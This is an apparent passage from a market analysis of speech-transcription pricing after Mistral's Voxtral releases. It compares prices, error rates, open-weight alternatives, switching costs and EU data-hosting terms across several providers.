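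Mistral's cheapest transcription service costs 3.5 times as much as it did in July 2025. According to TestingCatalog's *Mistral released Voxtral* (2025), prices then started at $0.001 a minute, and Mistral said the transcription service cost less than half as much as competing offerings.

| Release | Service | Per minute | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Voxtral Mini Transcribe | $0.001 | $60 |
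| February 2026 | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.003 | $180 |
| October 2026 | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | $0.0035 | $210 |

The last price is slightly uncertain. KIberblick found $0.0035 the day after the launch, and Artificial Analysis still listed that figure on 24 November, but Mistral gave the price as $0.003 in a December post. Mistral may have cut the price in the last week of November, or someone may have copied V2's price into the post by mistake. It seems safer to budget for $0.0035.

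The price of streaming transcription also rose, from $0.006 a minute on an earlier Mistral price list to $0.008 for the third generation. The larger Voxtral Small stayed at $0.004. Mistral cut its text-to-speech price from $16 to $13 per million characters.

*Voxtral 3 : l'agent vocal de Mistral à 4 centimes la minute* (2026), from Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, also notes that the price of transcription has risen between generations. Mistral has tripled its price, which is unusual for a company trying to start a price war, but customers do get more for their money. Speaker labels have been included since V2, and about 40 languages have been added since October.

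### Other companies' prices

The table compares older and newer models from seven companies, using Artificial Analysis' prices per 1,000 minutes and English word error rates from 24 November.

| Company | Older model | Newer model | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI-Transcribe-1.5: $6.00, 2.4% | MAI-Transcribe-2: $1.67, 2.0% | −72% |
| Google | Chirp 3: $16.00, 4.3% | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe: $5.00, 2.6% | −69% |
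| OpenAI | GPT-4o Transcribe: $6.00, 4.0% | GPT Transcribe: $4.50, 3.3% | −25% |
| ElevenLabs | Scribe v2: $3.67, 2.2% | Scribe v3: $3.33, 1.9% | −9% |
| Mistral | V2: $3.00, 3.6% | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3: $3.50, 2.2% | +17% |
| AssemblyAI | Universal: $2.50, 3.8% | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7: $3.50, 2.5% | +40% |
| StepFun | StepAudio 2.5 ASR: $0.37, 4.7% | StepAudio 3 ASR: $6.67, 2.5% | 18 times as much |

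All seven newer models make fewer errors. The four companies whose older models cost more than V2 lowered their prices, and the two whose older models cost less charge more for the new ones. Five of the seven newer models cost between $3.33 and $5.00, so prices have moved closer together, but they haven't fallen across the market as a whole since V2's launch.

ElevenLabs cut its price by much more than 9%. In a notice about new pay-as-you-go plans, it says it reduced Scribe v2 from $0.40 to $0.22 for customers on the Starter plan. The notice gives the unit as 1,000 tokens, which must be a mistake for an hour of audio. The price is now $0.20, half the original. The $0.40 price is further evidence against Mistral's one-fifth claim.

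The ElevenLabs cut looks more like a general change in pricing than a response to V2. In the same notice, ElevenLabs announced cuts of 55% on a text-to-speech price and 20% on voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations. V2 doesn't compete with either product. The timing would still fit a response to V2, since ElevenLabs probably made the cut between late February and June.

Microsoft introduced its lower price later, on 3 September, as a launch offer for the rest of 2026. It still charges $6.00 per 1,000 minutes for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and for its separate Azure Speech service.

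When the offer began, 24/7 Wall St. wrote that Microsoft was undercutting the "pricing power" of companies that sell only speech AI. This is the clearest published claim that one company's price put pressure on the others. But the offer can't explain ElevenLabs' price cut, which came months earlier.

AssemblyAI hasn't raised the price of an existing product. It still sells Universal at $2.50 per 1,000 minutes and charges $3.50 for better models. CostBench's *AssemblyAI Pricing Change* (2026), an automated price tracker, found the higher price on the company's website on 15 April, listed as $0.21 an hour. One of the models now available at $3.50 has an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for Universal-3 Pro. AssemblyAI has therefore competed mostly on accuracy, as the weakness of the third premise would suggest.

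OpenAI's GPT Transcribe was on sale by early September, when Microsoft compared its own model with it. It is hard to find a stated reason for GPT Transcribe's lower price or for Google's.

### Live transcription costs more

Streaming transcription generally costs more than transcribing finished recordings. At the end of September, Microsoft charged $9.00 per 1,000 minutes for its streaming model, more than five times its batch price. ElevenLabs and Deepgram charged $6.50. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) cited this as a sign that the market was "not yet a pure price war".

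On LiveKit, AssemblyAI also charges more for accuracy. Its Universal-3 Pro Streaming costs $0.0075 a minute, three times as much as the older Universal-Streaming.

But ElevenLabs has lowered its streaming price, and now lists Scribe v2 Realtime at $0.22 an hour, or $3.67 per 1,000 minutes. If the $6.50 figure was still current at the start of October, ElevenLabs cut the price by 44% within about two months. Mistral is unlikely to have prompted the cut, since it raised its own streaming price in the same period.

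### The third Voxtral generation

Mistral replaced V2 with two batch models, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 and the larger Voxtral Small Transcribe 3. On the AA-WER benchmark, the new Mini has a word error rate of 2.2% and Small 2.1%, compared with 3.6% for V2. The new Mini therefore makes about 39% fewer errors than V2.

The number of supported languages rose from 13 to more than 50. Mistral counted 50 in October, including all 24 official EU languages, but its December count of 53 included only 22 of them. Croatian, Irish and Maltese are missing from Mistral's main comparison with rivals, so anyone who needs one of them may want to check that the model supports it.

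That comparison uses FLEURS recordings in 45 languages. Mistral tested each service with and without specifying the language in advance, so each has two average error rates.

| Service | Lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 4.5% | 6.1% |
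| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The lower average is presumably the one with the language specified. If a company knows its callers speak Polish, it can specify Polish, and Gemini should then be about as accurate as Voxtral Mini. A hotline that takes calls in any language would do better with Voxtral or Microsoft.

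Mistral's best model only ties with Microsoft's, although the October announcement calls it state of the art and lists Whisper, Scribe v2 and Gemini as models it beats. The comparison also omits Scribe v3, which makes fewer errors in English than Scribe v2. Le Recul similarly says that several of the first places Mistral advertised are less clear than they seem.

The gaps between models depend on which languages are tested, as V2's 4% figure did. *微软最强转录 AI 模型* (DoNews, 2026) reports Microsoft's own FLEURS results for 60 languages, in which MAI-Transcribe-2 averaged a 5.2% error rate and GPT Transcribe at least 10.4%. GPT Transcribe therefore trails Microsoft's model by more than five points in Microsoft's selection of languages, compared with about two in Mistral's. OpenAI's model probably handles the additional languages badly, but a buyer with French and German recordings can ignore them.

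Mistral built Mini on a small language model, Ministral 3B, and Small on Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters. Training had four stages:

1. The model learned from a wide variety of audio. This took the longest.
2. Mistral doubled the amount of sound and text that the model could process at once.
3. The model trained briefly on high-quality examples, with smaller and smaller adjustments.
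4. Mistral corrected particular faults with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones.

The second stage may explain why Mini accepts only 60 minutes of audio. If Mistral started from the first Voxtral's limit of about 32,000 tokens, doubling it would give about 64,000. An hour of audio uses 45,000, which leaves reasonable room for the transcript and speaker labels.

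### Why Mistral replaced V2 so soon

V2 was Mistral's newest batch model for eight and a half months, from 4 February to 20 October. That is short for business software but normal for this market. The first Voxtral was replaced in less than seven months, and Microsoft released four versions of MAI-Transcribe between April and December.

Mistral doesn't seem to have given a specific reason for dropping V2, but several are likely. By October V2 made far more errors in English than the best rivals, and its speaker labels had fallen behind too. It also covered only 13 languages, while MAI-Transcribe-2 covered 60 and Scribe v2 more than 90. V2's low price was no help to a bank that needed to transcribe calls in Polish or Swedish, which V2 didn't support.

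Mistral's priorities had also changed. The October announcement is mainly about voice agents, which listen to a caller, decide what to do and answer aloud. Mistral charges $0.04 a minute for a complete agent, which is more than eleven times the price of transcription with Mini but half the $0.08 that ElevenLabs charges for an agent. Mistral now undercuts ElevenLabs by more on agents than on transcription. The new batch models come from the same family as the separate model that listens to live calls.

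Mistral released V2's replacement, Voxtral 3, as a "public preview", meaning customers can use it before the company considers it finished. KIberblick warns that prices and model names could still change, and says a preview is fine for prototypes but a problem when a business has made commitments to its customers. Mistral deprecated V2, apparently a finished product, only eleven days after releasing the previews. A cautious company might reasonably stay with V2 until Mistral either finishes Voxtral 3 or announces a retirement date for V2.

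### Competition from older open models

Mistral published the weights of the first Voxtral Mini, so other companies can run it and sell access. DeepInfra charges $0.001 a minute, according to its *Voxtral-Mini-3B-2507*. The first Voxtral Mini has an error rate of 3.8% on AA-WER, compared with 3.6% for V2.

| | Voxtral Mini at DeepInfra | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 hours | $60 | $180 |
| Errors per hour of English speech | 342 | 324 |
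| Time to transcribe an hour of audio | 69 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Speaker labels | no | yes |
| Languages | 9 | 13 |
| Longest recording | 30 to 40 minutes | 3 hours |

For short English recordings with one speaker each, such as voice messages, the older model is the better buy. V2's 0.2-point lead in accuracy could easily be chance. If the lead is real, V2 makes 18 fewer errors per hour of audio for an extra 12 cents, so it is worth the money when an error costs more than two thirds of a cent. Someone who pays for corrections would therefore still choose V2, though a more sensible choice would be one of the newer models that make far fewer errors than either.

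The comparison is almost meaningless for meetings, because V2's price includes speaker labels and the older model has none. It also covers only English. The older model wasn't built for Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Russian, and V2 was clearly better in Arabic on one of Mistral's two tests.

A call centre that records the agent and customer on separate channels could avoid the problem by sending each channel to DeepInfra as its own file. This would cost $120 for 1,000 hours of calls, $60 less than V2 with speaker labels, and the centre would know for certain who said what. But its software would need the time of each sentence to merge the two transcripts in the right order.

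The larger open model, Voxtral Small, is at least as strong a rival to V2. DeepInfra's *Voxtral-Small-24B-2507* lists it at $0.003 a minute, the same price as V2. Artificial Analysis gives Voxtral Small an error rate of 2.8%, though it tested Mistral's own service, which costs $0.004 a minute. If DeepInfra runs the model equally well, an English-speaking customer with short recordings and no need for speaker labels could get about 72 fewer errors per hour of audio than with V2, at the same price.

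DeepInfra also hosts Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which costs $2.00 per 1,000 minutes and has an error rate of 3.4%. It is cheaper than V2 and about as accurate, but takes around ten seconds longer to transcribe an hour of audio.

Customers with their own hardware can also download newer models. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, recommends two that allow free commercial use. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B covers 30 languages and takes up 4.7 GB. IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC covers seven languages, including English, French and German, and takes up less than 1 GB. Bartlett took these details from the developers' descriptions and didn't measure the models' accuracy, so a buyer would need to test both models.

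Open weights limit what a developer can charge, because any company with suitable chips can offer the same model for less. Bartlett and Le Recul both point out that Voxtral 3 is the first generation with no downloadable transcription model. Mistral may have had other reasons for this, but it means no hosting company can undercut Mistral on Voxtral 3 as DeepInfra does on the first Voxtral.

### How easy it is to switch

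The argument's second premise, that switching is easy, is mostly true for simple transcription. OpenRouter is a marketplace where one account gives access to many companies' models. Its *Voxtral Mini Transcribe* page lists a Mistral model, released there on 15 May 2026, at $0.003 a minute, and the price suggests that this model is V2. Microsoft sells MAI-Transcribe-2.5 through OpenRouter too, so a developer who already uses V2 there might need to change little more than the model's name.

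Voice agents can be flexible in the same way. Mistral built its agent kit on LiveKit's technology. Each stage is a separate model, so a company can use Mistral's model to transcribe the caller and another developer's to write the reply.

Switching services takes more work with each feature a customer uses. Speaker labels may arrive in a different format, and a list of 100 terms tuned for V2 may work less well with another service. The customer also has to find out whether the new service is good enough. KIberblick suggests keeping ten to twenty typical recordings with hand-corrected transcripts and running every new model on them. Preparing the transcripts could take a few days, but the customer only has to do it once, and it makes each later switch easier.

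### What companies offer besides a low price

Most transcription companies try to persuade buyers that something other than price matters. In *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, Google promises "accurate, polished, formatted text" and says that conventional models struggle with background noise and complex jargon. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe costs 12 cents an hour more than V2, a difference of two thirds. Text that needs no tidying could easily be worth that to someone dictating emails, but a court that needs every hesitation on the record would want a verbatim transcript.

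ElevenLabs sells a version of Scribe v2 for clinical recordings and says it makes 35% fewer errors on them than the ordinary version, which costs the same $0.20 an hour. Hospitals can also get the contract that American health privacy law requires, and a mode in which ElevenLabs keeps none of the audio. The clinical version costs two cents an hour more than Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, a very small premium if the 35% figure is even roughly right.

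ElevenLabs also competes on convenience. Its *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform* page advertises transcription alongside dubbing, music, voice agents and more than 17,500 synthetic voices. A studio that already pays ElevenLabs to dub films into Spanish has little reason to open an account elsewhere to save a few dollars on transcripts. 24/7 Wall St. makes a similar point about Microsoft, whose transcription comes with the rest of its cloud services.

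Microsoft promotes its model's quality while charging less than almost all its competitors. It warned in its December announcement that "one misheard product name" can spoil whatever a company builds on a transcript, and it lets customers supply up to 10,000 terms, compared with V2's 100. Microsoft also says the model came third for speaker labels and first for conversations in 21 languages in rankings by an outside company, DavidAI. If these results hold up, competitors will find it difficult to justify a higher price by accuracy alone.

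### European hosting and control of data

Apart from price, Mistral competes mainly by offering customers control over their data. It offers Voxtral 3 through what it calls an EU-hosted API or on the customer's own infrastructure, and says organizations can decide where their audio goes and whether anyone keeps it. A public hospital in Lyon may value that control more than saving ten cents an hour.

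KIberblick found in Mistral's documentation that the standard API address isn't tied to any location. To keep processing in the EU, developers have to use a separate European address, for which Mistral charges 10% more than the list price. The documentation mentions this surcharge for models billed by the token, so it may not apply to transcription. If it does, 1,000 hours with Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 would cost $231, $31 more than with Scribe v2.

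Mistral also keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, to detect abuse. Paying customers can apply for zero retention, and Mistral reviews each application individually. Even with the European address, Mistral may process account keys, billing records and usage statistics outside the EU. Le Recul argues that hosting in Europe doesn't determine how long a company keeps its customers' conversations. On retention alone, DeepInfra's offer looks simpler because it labels both of its Voxtral models "zero retention".

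A customer that runs the model on its own servers avoids most of these problems, because the audio never leaves its premises. To do this with Voxtral 3, a customer must contact Mistral's sales team, and there is no public price. Mistral also offers large customers regional data controls, service guarantees, higher request limits and dedicated support. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a European supplier, but they are unrelated to V2's low price, and the customers who care most about them probably never paid the list price.

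### Who gained

Buyers gained the most from the changes after the launch. A call centre with 10,000 hours of English calls a month could save $800 a month by moving from V2 to MAI-Transcribe-2 in November. It would also get about 1.4 million fewer errors a month if its calls resemble the recordings in AA-WER. Customers who stayed with Scribe v2 now pay half as much as before.

It is much harder to tell which sellers gained, because revenue figures for transcription alone are scarce. DeepInfra has announced $107 million in new funding, but it hosts many kinds of AI model, so investors may have paid little attention to speech. SpaceXAI says its voice technology handles tens of thousands of customer-support calls a day and has transcribed millions of hours of video narration. It announced those figures along with a new product, and they don't show whether the customers came from a rival.

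The only easily found public usage figure for V2 is 2.33 million tokens a week, from a copy of OpenRouter's listing. If OpenRouter counts 12.5 tokens per second of audio, the rate Voxtral models use, that is about 52 hours of audio a week, worth roughly $9. Most customers presumably buy directly from Mistral, so V2's total sales could be thousands of times higher.
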